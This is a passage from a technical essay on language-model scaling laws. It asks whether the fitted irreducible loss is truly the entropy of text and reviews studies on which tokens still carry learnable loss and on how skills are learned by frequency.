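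| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260–0.334) | 0.395 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 20% (16–34%) |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260–0.334) | 0.446 (Delphi, 9.7 billion weights) | 29% (25–42%) |

The reducible share has no units, so it is easier to compare between rows than the floor, but it depends on both the model and the text. On the same web pages, with the same floor, it is 29% for the mid-sized Delphi model and 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

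### If the floor is real

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that nearly all of a strong model's loss creates no lasting pressure on it to improve. By the refit, 92% of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, like the loss on a fair coin flip. Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.2, and an ideal predictor would still have one of 6.2.

This reading depends on E being the entropy of the text, which is doubtful partly because the estimate of E can change with the formula used to fit the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives a large irreducible loss for code, while a rival formula gives one near zero.

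Total loss also understates progress when the reducible share is small. In the refit, a hundredfold increase in computing power lowers Chinchilla's total loss by only 4%, from 1.97 to 1.89 nats, but removes 56% of the reducible loss, which is what the model had left to learn from the text.

Only some of the reducible loss has to do with inference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared three Delphi models that had 9.7 billion weights each and differed only in their random seeds. The models' average loss was 0.446 nats per byte, and combining their predictions lowered it to 0.435. They estimate that combining a very large number of such models would lower it to about 0.430. If the floor is 0.317, that total drop of 0.016 is about an eighth of the reducible loss, and it comes from random differences between training runs. Poorly calibrated confidence seems to matter much less. Adjusting the probabilities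 of 45 open models, without giving them new information about the context, lowered the loss by less than 0.34%.

Some of the reducible loss comes from missing facts and from inferences that people can already make, so superhuman inference could remove less than the shares in the table. By the central estimate, it could remove less than 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on recent web pages, or about 0.08 nats per token at 4.8 bytes per token.

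Chinchilla's reducible loss averages only 0.16 nats per token, but it could be much higher on some tokens. The loss might be spread across every token, as it would be if all the model's probabilities were slightly wrong. It could also come entirely from one token in fifty, with about 8 nats of reducible loss on each, if the model predicted all the others as well as possible. The scaling fits are consistent with both cases because they use only each model's average loss.

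## Is the floor a property of text or of the models that were fitted?

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) interprets the fitted constant E in the usual way, as the entropy of natural text. This interpretation holds only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data it was fitted to and the networks would eventually learn the true distribution. If either condition fails, some of the "irreducible" loss may be reducible.

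### Different floors can fit the same losses

Suppose researchers train five models, with 1 to 16 billion weights, on as much text as each can use. The table gives the loss in nats per token under two formulas, where N is the number of weights in billions.

| N | 1.80 + 0.60/N^0.40 | 1.60 + 0.79/N^0.255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.400 | 2.390 |
| 2 | 2.255 | 2.262 |
| 4 | 2.145 | 2.155 |
| 8 | 2.061 | 2.065 |
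| 16 | 1.998 | 1.990 |
| 1,000 | 1.838 | 1.736 |
| Unlimited | 1.80 | 1.60 |

For the five trained models, the two formulas' predictions differ by at most about 0.01 nats. The second formula has a lower floor but declines more slowly, and these differences nearly cancel over this range. Yet for the largest trained model, 10% of the loss is reducible under the first formula and 20% under the second. Training a model with a trillion weights could show which formula is more accurate, because their predictions at that size differ by 0.10 nats.

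Real fits can be looser than this. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The mean squared error was 0.00048, a typical miss of about 0.02 nats. The same paper shows the trade-off between floor and exponent in six models from Pythia, an open model family. Leaving out the floor roughly halved the exponent and raised the squared error almost tenfold. A floor of zero is therefore unlikely under this formula, but a floor slightly below the best-fitting one would raise the error far less.

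The estimated floor also depends on the formula used to extrapolate. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited*, compressed growing amounts of text with a program that predicts each character from the few before it. At 7.8 billion characters, text from the *New York Times* compressed to 1.599 bits per character. They extrapolated to unlimited text with two formulas, each with three adjustable constants. A power law plus a floor gave a limit of 1.500, and a formula that levels off more slowly gave 1.342. The reducible part is therefore 0.10 bits under the power law and 0.26 under the slower formula. The slower formula fitted the newspaper better, while the power law fitted James Joyce's *Ulysses* better.

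A fit can produce a floor where none exists. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated benchmark error curves that fall to zero with enough resources, and fitted a power law plus a floor to them. Depending on the shape of the curve, the fitted floor made up between 1% and 98% of the error. The simulations copied published benchmark curves, which typically have about 11 models each, so the problem may be smaller in scaling fits with hundreds of runs.

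Loss that falls very slowly is especially likely to be counted as part of the fitted constant. Suppose one part of the loss is 0.20/N^0.02 nats, where N is the number of weights in billions. Between 1 and 16 billion weights, it falls only from 0.200 to 0.189, so a fit over that range would treat nearly all of it as floor. Any kind of inference that models acquire only gradually as they grow would have this effect. Extrapolation can also put the floor too low, as the first Chinchilla fit did if the corrected estimate of 1.82 is closer to the truth than the original 1.69.

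### Floors differ between model families

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a floor of 1.82 nats per token for the Chinchilla runs and 2.80 for networks with only two layers and 100 tokens of context. The two sets of runs used different text, which may explain some of the gap. Still, 2.80 is a poor estimate of the entropy of English, and a reader couldn't tell that from the fit alone.

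The researchers also generated artificial text with small networks of two and four layers, then trained two-layer networks on it. The results for the two kinds of text were nearly identical. The researchers suspect that a two-layer network can't clearly distinguish them. If so, any extra structure in the four-layer text became part of the floor for the two-layer networks trained on it.

The floor may also depend on the network's design. According to Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, transformers, the standard design, cannot reliably keep track of a state that changes many times, because this takes a long series of steps. Recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one token to the next, can do some of this tracking. They proved that a hybrid of the two can solve problems related to running code that neither can solve alone. Their hybrid with 7 billion weights needed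 35% fewer training tokens than a comparable transformer to reach the same loss on web text. This is evidence that the hybrid learns faster, but its floor may or may not be lower.

Majumdar takes the floor to be the entropy of the task, regardless of the model, and proves that no model's output can carry more information about the right answer than the input does. This theorem sets a lower limit on every model's loss, but it does not guarantee that a particular family of networks can reach that limit. A scaling fit estimates only the loss that the family approaches with scale.

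### Hilberg's hypothesis

A short context also raises the floor. Shannon thought the entropy per letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a decline proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of letters. If that decline never stopped, the entropy per letter would approach zero. A longer text would still contain more information, but the total would grow in proportion to √n instead of n. Takahira and colleagues call this a minority view, because most experiments point to a limit above zero.

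Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, uses a weaker version that allows a positive limit. The total entropy of the first n tokens is

H(n) = hn + cn^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here h is the entropy per token that remains however long the text becomes. The entropy of the next token is roughly the slope of this curve, h + cβn^(β−1), so each token is a little more predictable than the last. Compression experiments in several languages give a β of about 0.8. The excess over h then falls as n^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as much context. With Hilberg's original value of 0.5, halving it would take four times as much context.

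*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four language models with up to about 10,000 characters of context. On C4 the loss was still falling at the longest contexts, while on poetry it seemed to level off. The decline was much slower than the results for short contexts would suggest. The floor fitted to models with short contexts therefore includes some loss that more context would remove.

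Removing this loss may not require deep inference. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* attributes the slow decline to remaining uncertainty about the effective grammar of the particular text. Scheibner and colleagues similarly suggest that some hidden variable may run through the whole document, and that a longer context allows a more precise estimate of it. On either account, the predictor improves by learning about the particular document, as a human reader does.

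### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Dębowski derives Hilberg's hypothesis from word frequencies, then derives the scaling law from that hypothesis. A toy model called the Santa Fe process illustrates the derivation. It has an infinite list of yes-or-no facts, each settled permanently by a coin flip. Every token in the text names one fact and gives its answer.

1. Zipf's law describes how often each fact comes up. The kth most common fact has a probability proportional to k^(−1/β).
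2. Heaps' law follows. The number of different facts in the first t tokens grows in proportion to t^β, because rarer facts keep turning up, but less and less often.
3. Hilberg's hypothesis follows from this. The answer costs one bit the first time a fact comes up and nothing after that, so the total entropy includes a term that grows as t^β.
4. The scaling law comes last. A model trained on t tokens has to guess the answer to any fact it hasn't seen. Such facts come up with a probability proportional to t^(β−1), so the loss approaches its floor as a power of the amount of training text.

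A model with room for only n facts minimizes its loss by storing the n most common ones, and its loss on the others falls as n^(1−1/β). If β is 0.8, the loss can fall no faster than training text to the power −0.2 and model size to the power −0.25. The corrected Chinchilla fit has steeper exponents, 0.366 for training text and 0.348 for model size. The true decline could therefore be slower than the fit implies, with a lower floor, as in the two-formula example. Alternatively, the estimate of 0.8 may be too high because the compression program missed some regularities in the text.

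The toy process gives a smooth scaling law even though the model only has to memorize. All of the reducible loss comes from coin flips that the model has not yet been trained on or has no room to store. A smooth power law is therefore no evidence that reducible loss involves inference.

The general proof needs assumptions at each step, including that text can be divided into facts and answers in this way and that mentions of the same fact don't cluster too much. Dębowski leaves open why real language should satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis. The theory treats limited computing power as a limit on how much information a model can hold, so it doesn't cover answers that the text determines but that are hard to work out.

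### Loss that looks random to a limited predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined entropy relative to a family of predictors, which they call V. The V-entropy of an outcome Y given a context X is

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f(Y|X) that any predictor f in V can achieve

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's entropy, written H. Removing predictors from V can only raise the V-entropy or leave it unchanged. A model's loss therefore has three parts:

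loss = H + (H_V − H) + (loss − H_V)

No predictor can reduce the loss below the entropy H. Some predictor could remove the difference H_V − H, but no member of the family can. A better member of the same family could remove the loss above H_V. Even a perfect extrapolation gives H_V, so its estimate of the irreducible loss includes H_V − H.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which become useful to a limited predictor only once someone decrypts them.

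A network with unlimited weights could store the answer to every possible hash, which would reduce its loss on them to the entropy. But a table covering all 256-bit hashes would need about 10^77 entries, so the loss on the hashed text stays flat across every size of network that people can train, and the fitted constant includes all of it.

Finzi and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment. They took random rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and applied a simple rule to each row 48 times. They then trained a language model to predict the last row from the first. They used three rules, and under each one the first row fully determines the last, so the entropy of the last row given the first is zero. Under one rule, the model quickly learned to predict the last row. Under another, its loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computing power. Under the third, known as rule 30,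 the model made no progress, and its loss looked just like the loss on coin flips.

With only eight steps of rule 30, a model could predict the last row from the first as well as theoretically possible, but when it had to predict the first row from the last, its loss stayed above the entropy. Researchers believe that rule 30 is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Finzi and colleagues also proposed a measure called time-bounded entropy. Of all the programs that can predict the data within a given time limit, they choose the one that minimises its length plus its expected loss on the data, both in bits. That program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, and its length is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data. When they estimate these quantities with neural networks, the time limit covers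 training as well as prediction. V-entropy limits only the predictor, so the best member of V could be impossible to find with any feasible training.

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has tiny Shannon entropy, but it provably has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for any observer whose running time grows only as a power of the length of the data. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on them.

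A larger family of models can have a lower floor. For example, a network that writes out intermediate steps before each prediction can compute things that it could not compute in a single pass.

### Estimating the entropy of single tokens

Reliable entropy estimates for individual tokens would separate noise tokens from learnable hard tokens without any curve fitting. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) tried to produce such estimates with a two-part model. An encoder reads a whole passage, including the tokens still to be predicted, and compresses it into a short code. A decoder then predicts each token from the code and the tokens before it. The length of the code plus the decoder's total loss estimates the passage's entropy, and this estimate should, on average, be too high if anything. To estimate the entropy of the last token, they subtract the total for the passage without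 that token from the total for the passage with it. The code's length is the same in both totals, so it cancels out.

The subtraction is sensitive to small errors. A passage of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of about 2,500 nats in models like theirs, so an error of 0.1% in either total is as large as the average loss on one token. Even if both estimates are too high, their difference can be too low.

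Badger and Neligeorge's models were small, with 75 to 250 million weights. After 33 billion tokens of training, the decoder's loss on full-length passages was 2.30 nats per token. The code added 0.35, for a total of 2.64, compared with 2.55 for an ordinary language model that needed similar computing power. The new method therefore still gave a looser estimate than the ordinary model's loss did. They expected it to overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens.

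They also suggested, with less confidence, that the decoder's loss could approach zero after at least 300 billion tokens. This is implausible because the code contains only half a bit per token, so on average it can reduce the decoder's loss by no more than that much. For the loss to reach zero, the entropy of the text would have to be about 0.13 bits per byte, less than a quarter of the floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated for FineWeb-Edu.

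For individual tokens, a faster version of the method agreed only loosely with the losses of an ordinary model (R² = 0.33). Badger and Neligeorge then trained another network to reproduce the entropy estimates. The network explained 92% of the variation in the estimates when its input included the token itself, but only 37% when its input was just the preceding text. Even identifying predictable tokens in advance seems hard, and these estimates are too rough to show how much of the floor is noise.

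### Which way the errors run

Extrapolation can put the fitted floor above or below the entropy of the text, while short contexts, limited network designs and limited computing power can only put it above. The fitted constant is therefore more likely to include some reducible loss than to fall below the entropy, though extrapolation error could outweigh this bias in any particular fit.

A small error in the estimated floor would greatly change the estimate of reducible loss. If 5% of the corrected Chinchilla floor, or 0.09 nats per token, were reducible, Chinchilla's reducible loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.25 nats per token.

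Some of the hidden loss may need only a longer context or more memory to remove, and some, such as the loss on hashed text, may be out of reach for any feasible system. Some may need superhuman inference. For example, if none of the fitted models had made any progress toward a theory of the unknown disease, all the loss that such a theory could remove would be in the constant. Scaling fits cannot show how much of the loss needs superhuman inference, because any loss that none of the models has begun to reduce adds to the constant in the same way, whatever it would take to remove it.

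## Which tokens carry the loss that can still be reduced?

A model's average loss can fall while its predictions of some kinds of token get worse. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes networks with 85 million weights, trained on 30 billion tokens with vocabularies of different sizes. A larger vocabulary lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words but raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The average still fell because frequent words account for most of the loss. Finding the reducible loss therefore requires looking at individual tokens, where it is easy to mistake noise for difficulty.

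### Telling noise from difficulty

A high loss on one token may not mean that the prediction was poor. Suppose 98% of letters of a certain kind end with "sincerely" and 2% with "cheers", and a model assigns exactly those probabilities. No model could do better on average, but every "cheers" has a loss of 3.91 nats. Any list of the highest-loss tokens will include many unlikely outcomes like this one.

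Comparing the model with a larger one helps. For any class of tokens, the difference between their average losses is

loss of small model − loss of large model = KL(p‖q_small) − KL(p‖q_large)

The entropy is the same for both models, so it cancels out. The last term can't be negative, so the small model's reducible loss on those tokens is at least as large as the difference, and we don't need to estimate the entropy to know this. This holds only for averages, because the worse predictor can have the lower loss on a single coin flip.

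Another way to find these tokens is to compare independently trained models. The models should all assign heads a probability of one half on a coin flip. They are more likely to disagree on a hard token that can be learned, because each has learned somewhat different things.

Researchers can also track the loss on a single token through training. The loss on a learnable token should drop at some point, while the loss on a noise token levels off once the model has learned the frequencies. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted S-shaped curves to the losses of single tokens and found that most of the learning on each token happens within a limited stretch of training.

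Like scaling fits, all of these methods can detect a difficulty only if some existing model has begun to overcome it. Tokens that can be predicted only with a theory of the unknown disease would look like noise if no model had even a partial theory.

### Tokens that a larger model can predict

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. One of its examples is "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. A small model may be uncertain in both cases, but a larger model should be uncertain only in the second.

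They ran LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion weights on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorized them. They kept the tokens on which the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, which is as uncertain as an even choice among four to eight tokens. A token counted as resolved if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as unresolved if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Entropy doesn't depend on which token came next, so a lucky guess can't affect the label. But the method assumes that the large model is usually right when it is confident.

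The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activations alone. On a test set with equal numbers of resolved and unresolved tokens, where guessing would score 50%, the probe was right 85% of the time and a rule based only on the small model's entropy was right 55% of the time. Although the probe was trained only on Wikipedia, it was right 72% of the time on computer code and 80% on question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange. These tests left out borderline tokens. In a separate Wikipedia test that included them, accuracy was about 75%.

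The small model's activations therefore contain information about whether the context determines the next token, even when the model can't predict that token. This may be because recognizing that a sentence calls for the name of a country takes much less knowledge than naming the right country.

Ahdritz and colleagues also ran a second test, which needed no probe. They gave the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate answers, then the same prompt again. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the suggested answer, and a model facing an open choice to be less influenced by it. The test was right 66% of the time with the same pair of LLaMA models, but it failed on Pythia models.

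The labels have errors in both directions. If neither model has learned a fact, a token that depends on it counts as unresolved, just as noise does. A token that nobody could have worked out counts as resolved if the large model has memorized the passage. The researchers also note that larger models learn regularities that people may overlook, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms, so text that looks like a free choice to a reader may be partly predictable.

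Researchers compared the LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion weights on extracts from Wikipedia to see which tokens a larger model resolves. The tokens on which only the larger model was confident tended to be dates, people and technical terms, so much of what it adds on this kind of text seems to be knowledge. The comparison doesn't show how common such tokens are, because the researchers picked out examples by inspection and balanced their test sets.

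### Loss curves on mathematical text

In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model's loss on individual tokens changed during training. They took TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion weights, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens, they measured the model's loss on each of about 320,000 test tokens.

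They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how far the line rose or fell. If the line moved by no more than 0.2, they compared the token's final loss with the average over all tokens. They later repeated the analysis with Mistral-7B.

| Loss during training | TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | Mistral (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.2 | 26% | 28% |
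| Stayed below average | 51% | 51% |
| Stayed above average | 11% | 8% |
| Rose by more than 0.2 | 12% | 13% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens became clearly easier to predict. The loss on a token can rise even when the model's prediction improves. If a token's true probability in its context is 5% and the model first gives it 20%, correcting this to 5% raises the loss on that token from 1.61 to 3.00 nats.

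Lin and colleagues attribute the persistently high losses mainly to noise. They found that most tokens whose losses kept fluctuating came from messy text, including gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references. In ordinary prose, they found similar fluctuations on common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks, where a writer often has several acceptable choices.

But the 11% is not a measurement of noise, even on this text, because a loss could also stay high when the calculation is too hard for the model. Fewer tokens kept a high loss in Mistral than in TinyLlama, as one would expect if some of TinyLlama's high-loss tokens were learnable. This is weak evidence, because "high" meant above each model's own average loss and the two models had different earlier training.

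### Training only on the useful tokens

The same paper introduced Rho-1, a set of models trained on only some of the tokens in each batch. The researchers illustrate the idea with a sentence about a farm that has 35 hens and 12 pigs, interrupted by a timestamp and a username. The context determines the total of 47 animals but not the timestamp or username.

They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, then scored each token in the web text by its excess loss:

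excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Suppose the model in training has a loss of 4.0 nats on the timestamp and the reference model has a loss of 3.9. The excess is only 0.1, so the token is probably noise. If the losses on "47" are 3.0 and 0.5, the excess is 2.5, and the model in training can still learn to predict the token better. An easy token has a low loss under both models, so its excess is also small. For TinyLlama, the researchers computed the training loss on only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess. The other tokens stayed in the text as context but had no direct effect on the weights.

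TinyLlama averaged 21.6% on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, after ordinary training on 15 billion tokens, and 38.1% after selective training on the same text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was 6.4% with ordinary training and 29.8% with selective training. On the harder MATH problems, the scores were 2.4% and 14.0%. Mistral-7B averaged 55.8% with ordinary training and 66.2% with selective training.

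Much of this gain probably came from steering training toward certain content rather than from removing noise. The reference model was trained on clean mathematics problems, many of them written by GPT models, so it had low loss on similar text. In another experiment, the reference model was trained only on OpenWebMath itself, and the researchers kept tokens on which it had both low loss and low uncertainty. On the six tests used in both experiments, this raised TinyLlama's average by 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%. With the curated reference model, the gain on the same tests was 22.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also used different scoring rules.

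Token selection may also help less when the reference model is much weaker than the model being trained. Selecting tokens with a reference model based on TinyLlama raised Llama-2-7B's average score only from 43.5% to 44.4%. The researchers tested no model with more than 7 billion weights, and they suggest that very large models might learn to concentrate on useful text without token selection.

Even so, Rho-1 shows that tokens with similar losses can differ greatly in how much training on them helps. It doesn't show that the useful tokens required unusual inference, since most of the selected tokens had mathematical content and the tests were problems that people can solve.

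### Gains on moderately difficult tokens

More recent evidence comes from a change to how training starts. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models that began with random weights of either the standard size or a much smaller size. With some adjustments to the network's design, the smaller starting weights gave a lower final loss. To find out which tokens had improved, the researchers compared the two models' predictions on 4 billion test tokens. For each token that came next, they calculated

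gain = 2 × (p_small − p_standard) / (p_small + p_standard)

where p_small is the probability from the model with small starting weights and p_standard is the probability from the other. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain is 0.67. For changes of this size or smaller, the gain is close to the reduction in loss in nats, which here is 0.69.

Most tokens changed little or became slightly harder to predict, but a minority became much easier. Hang and colleagues divided the tokens into ten equal groups by the two models' average loss. The gain peaked on moderately to highly difficult tokens and was smaller in the hardest group, which consisted mostly of noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. In one short derivation about a quadratic function, the model with small starting weights was better at predicting the derivative, the slope, the condition that the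 gradient is zero and the resulting critical point, all of which follow from earlier lines.

This is good evidence that these models did not have the most to gain on the tokens with the highest loss. However, ranking tokens by loss guarantees some noise in the hardest group, because an unlikely token has a high loss even when the model predicted its probability perfectly. The hardest group could also contain tokens that require inferences neither model could make, which this comparison can't distinguish from noise.

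The researchers attribute the gains to better use of context and better reasoning. The test scores suggest that factual knowledge improved too. For models with 1.5 billion weights, the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose from 8.8% to 13.0%. Scores also rose from 2.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and from 6% to 10% on MATH500. Even the better model failed more than nine in ten GSM8K problems, so its reasoning was still far below human level.

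### Where independently trained models disagree

If one model gives "43" a probability of 0.6 after "17 + 26 =" and another gives it 0.1, at least one of them can still improve. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by averaging the models' log-probabilities to get a pooled prediction:

disagreement = average over models of KL(pooled prediction‖model's prediction)

The result equals the amount by which pooling lowers the average loss. It is zero when all the models agree, even if they are all uncertain. If both models in the example put the rest of their probability on the same wrong answer, their average loss is 1.41 nats, all of it reducible. Pooling lowers it by only 0.17 nats. The other 1.24 nats come from error the models share, which their disagreement doesn't measure.

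The researchers tested how disagreement depends on difficulty with Pythia models of 14 to 410 million weights, using six to ten models at each size that differed only in their random seeds. They divided the tokens of recent web pages into six groups by how uncertain another model, OLMo-7B, was about them, so each group contained the same tokens at every size of Pythia model.

Across all tokens, disagreement fell 37%, from 0.047 to 0.030 nats per byte, between the smallest Pythia models and the largest, which are nearly 30 times the size. It fell more slowly on the harder tokens, so they accounted for a growing share of the remaining disagreement. Another pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights followed the same pattern.

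If the difficult tokens were pure noise and the models had learned their frequencies, this disagreement would disappear. Its slow decline suggests that difficult tokens still carry some learnable loss. But the models may only be learning the frequencies more precisely. When 50 words could reasonably come next, estimating how often each one does takes a lot of text but no deep inference. OLMo-7B's uncertainty can't distinguish noise from tokens that a better model could infer, because it is high for both noise and anything OLMo-7B can't infer.

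The researchers also tested the models on chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas and proofs written in the programming language Lean, where disagreement was in some cases several times as high as on ordinary web pages. Much of this text follows strict rules, so inference could plausibly help predict it, but many of the models had also had little training on such formats.

### Facts, calculation or reasoning?

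These studies do not show which kind of difficulty dominates in ordinary web text, because none of them sorted a representative sample of learnable tokens by what it would take to predict them. Their examples mostly reflect the text the researchers chose. They were names, dates and technical terms in Wikipedia articles, and totals and derivation steps in mathematical text. Factual knowledge is the best supported answer for encyclopedic text, but the evidence comes from inspecting examples and from models that are now several generations old.

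There is even less evidence on long-range reference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave three pairs of Qwen models up to 32,768 tokens of earlier text from books. Disagreement between the models in each pair fell sharply over the first few words of context but changed little after a few dozen tokens. Distant text may still matter, because disagreement stays the same if both models use a detail from an earlier chapter equally well or both miss it.

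None of these studies measured how much of the reducible loss can be reduced only through superhuman inference, and there seems to be no published estimate. To make one, researchers would have to find tokens that only a larger model can predict, then check which of them the model still predicts better than experts who have the same context, reference works and plenty of time. The comparison with experts is needed because the larger model may simply have memorized more facts.

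## Are skills learned in order of how often they are used?

If predicting text rarely requires a certain inference, a model may learn it late in training or never. Dębowski's Santa Fe process gives a reason to expect this for facts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to skills of every kind, including reasoning.

### A smooth curve from separate skills

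The theory makes three assumptions:

1. A network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A skill can be a single fact or a procedure such as addition.
2. The network learns the most useful skills first.
3. The kth most common skill helps to predict a share p_k of all tokens, and this share follows a power law, p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1). The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1.

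In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one skill. The loss on a token is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (sum of p_k over all k above n)

The sum of k^−(α+1) over all k above n is about n^−α/α, so

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The constant a is the floor, and the excess loss falls as n^−α. The average loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

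If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the excess falls as model size to the power −α. For training text, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn each skill. A text of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn is skill n, where D × p_n = τ. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that reading the same text again does not help with the rarest skills, because it supplies no new examples of them.

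The table gives some consequences of an α of about 0.34, from the Chinchilla fits, and of 0.076, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020.

| | α = 0.34 | α = 0.076 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in skills needed to halve the excess loss | 8 times | 9,000 times |
| Increase in training text needed to halve it | 15 times | 18,000 times |
| Rank of a skill that one token in a billion needs | 2 millionth | 20 millionth |
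| Share of all learnable loss that comes from rarer skills than this | 0.6% | 27% |

The value of 0.076 comes from a formula without a floor, which treats all of the loss as reducible. If the fitted floors are about right, 0.34 is the better estimate, and skills needed less than once in a billion tokens account for only about 0.6% of what a network can learn. But the fitted floors may include loss from a long tail of rare skills, so the true share could be well above that. The calculation also assumes that every skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount.

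### Parity puzzles and clusters of gradients

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of 600 bits. One of the first 500 bits was set to 1 to identify the subtask, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three of the other 100 bits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4.

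The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, usually earlier for more common subtasks. The average over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. Learning time scaled with a subtask's frequency p as p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, so a subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why networks learn such tasks in stages. Training changes the weights that serve common skills much faster than those that serve rare ones, so the skills hardly interfere with each other.

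Language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Those tokens may depend on more than one skill, or learning may be gradual. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything comes in separate pieces.

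They also looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well and computed the gradient of the loss on each. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the network, so the researchers grouped them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence.

If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow the same power law as the skills. Pythia's scaling curve implied an exponent of −1.08, and the groups gave −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The researchers called this result tentative. On the parity puzzles, where they knew the exponent was −1.4, the method gave −1.1. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows α to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both values in the table, so the grouping can't show how much of the loss comes from rare skills.

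### When models learn each token

Wang provides larger-scale evidence from ordinary text, with more than 110 training runs. The longest trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics and code. Another 50 runs varied the amount of text from 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 more varied the model's size from about 400 million to 6 billion weights, using 10 billion tokens each.

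The S-shaped curves that the researchers fitted to single tokens have the form

loss at step t = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is the step at the middle of the drop, and λ measures how sudden the drop is. This τ is unrelated to the threshold above.

The average of the fitted curves closely matched the model's overall loss. The drops had nearly the same shape once the researchers lined them up by learning time, but their timing varied. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, roughly as a power law. The researchers could reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell using only the number of tokens being learned at each step, smoothed by the typical shape of a drop. The same held when they varied the amount of text or the size of the model.

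This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve combines many separate improvements that happen at different times. It is weaker evidence for separate skills, because the method fits only one main drop in loss to each token and can't show whether several skills contributed.

An appendix compares average learning times across kinds of text. Models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest, then mathematics and factual text, and then worked reasoning, question-and-answer text and code. They learned rare tokens later than common ones. They also learned tokens later if those tokens needed a longer context, measured as the shortest context that recovered 90% of the model's full performance. This trend continued past 256 tokens of context.

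Models learn reasoning-heavy text late, on average. But these are three separate comparisons, and reasoning text may also contain rarer words, need longer contexts or make up less of the training data, so the averages don't show how much of the delay comes from the reasoning itself. The median drop on reasoning text was within 2% of the median for all text, so the late learning didn't bring an unusually large gain.

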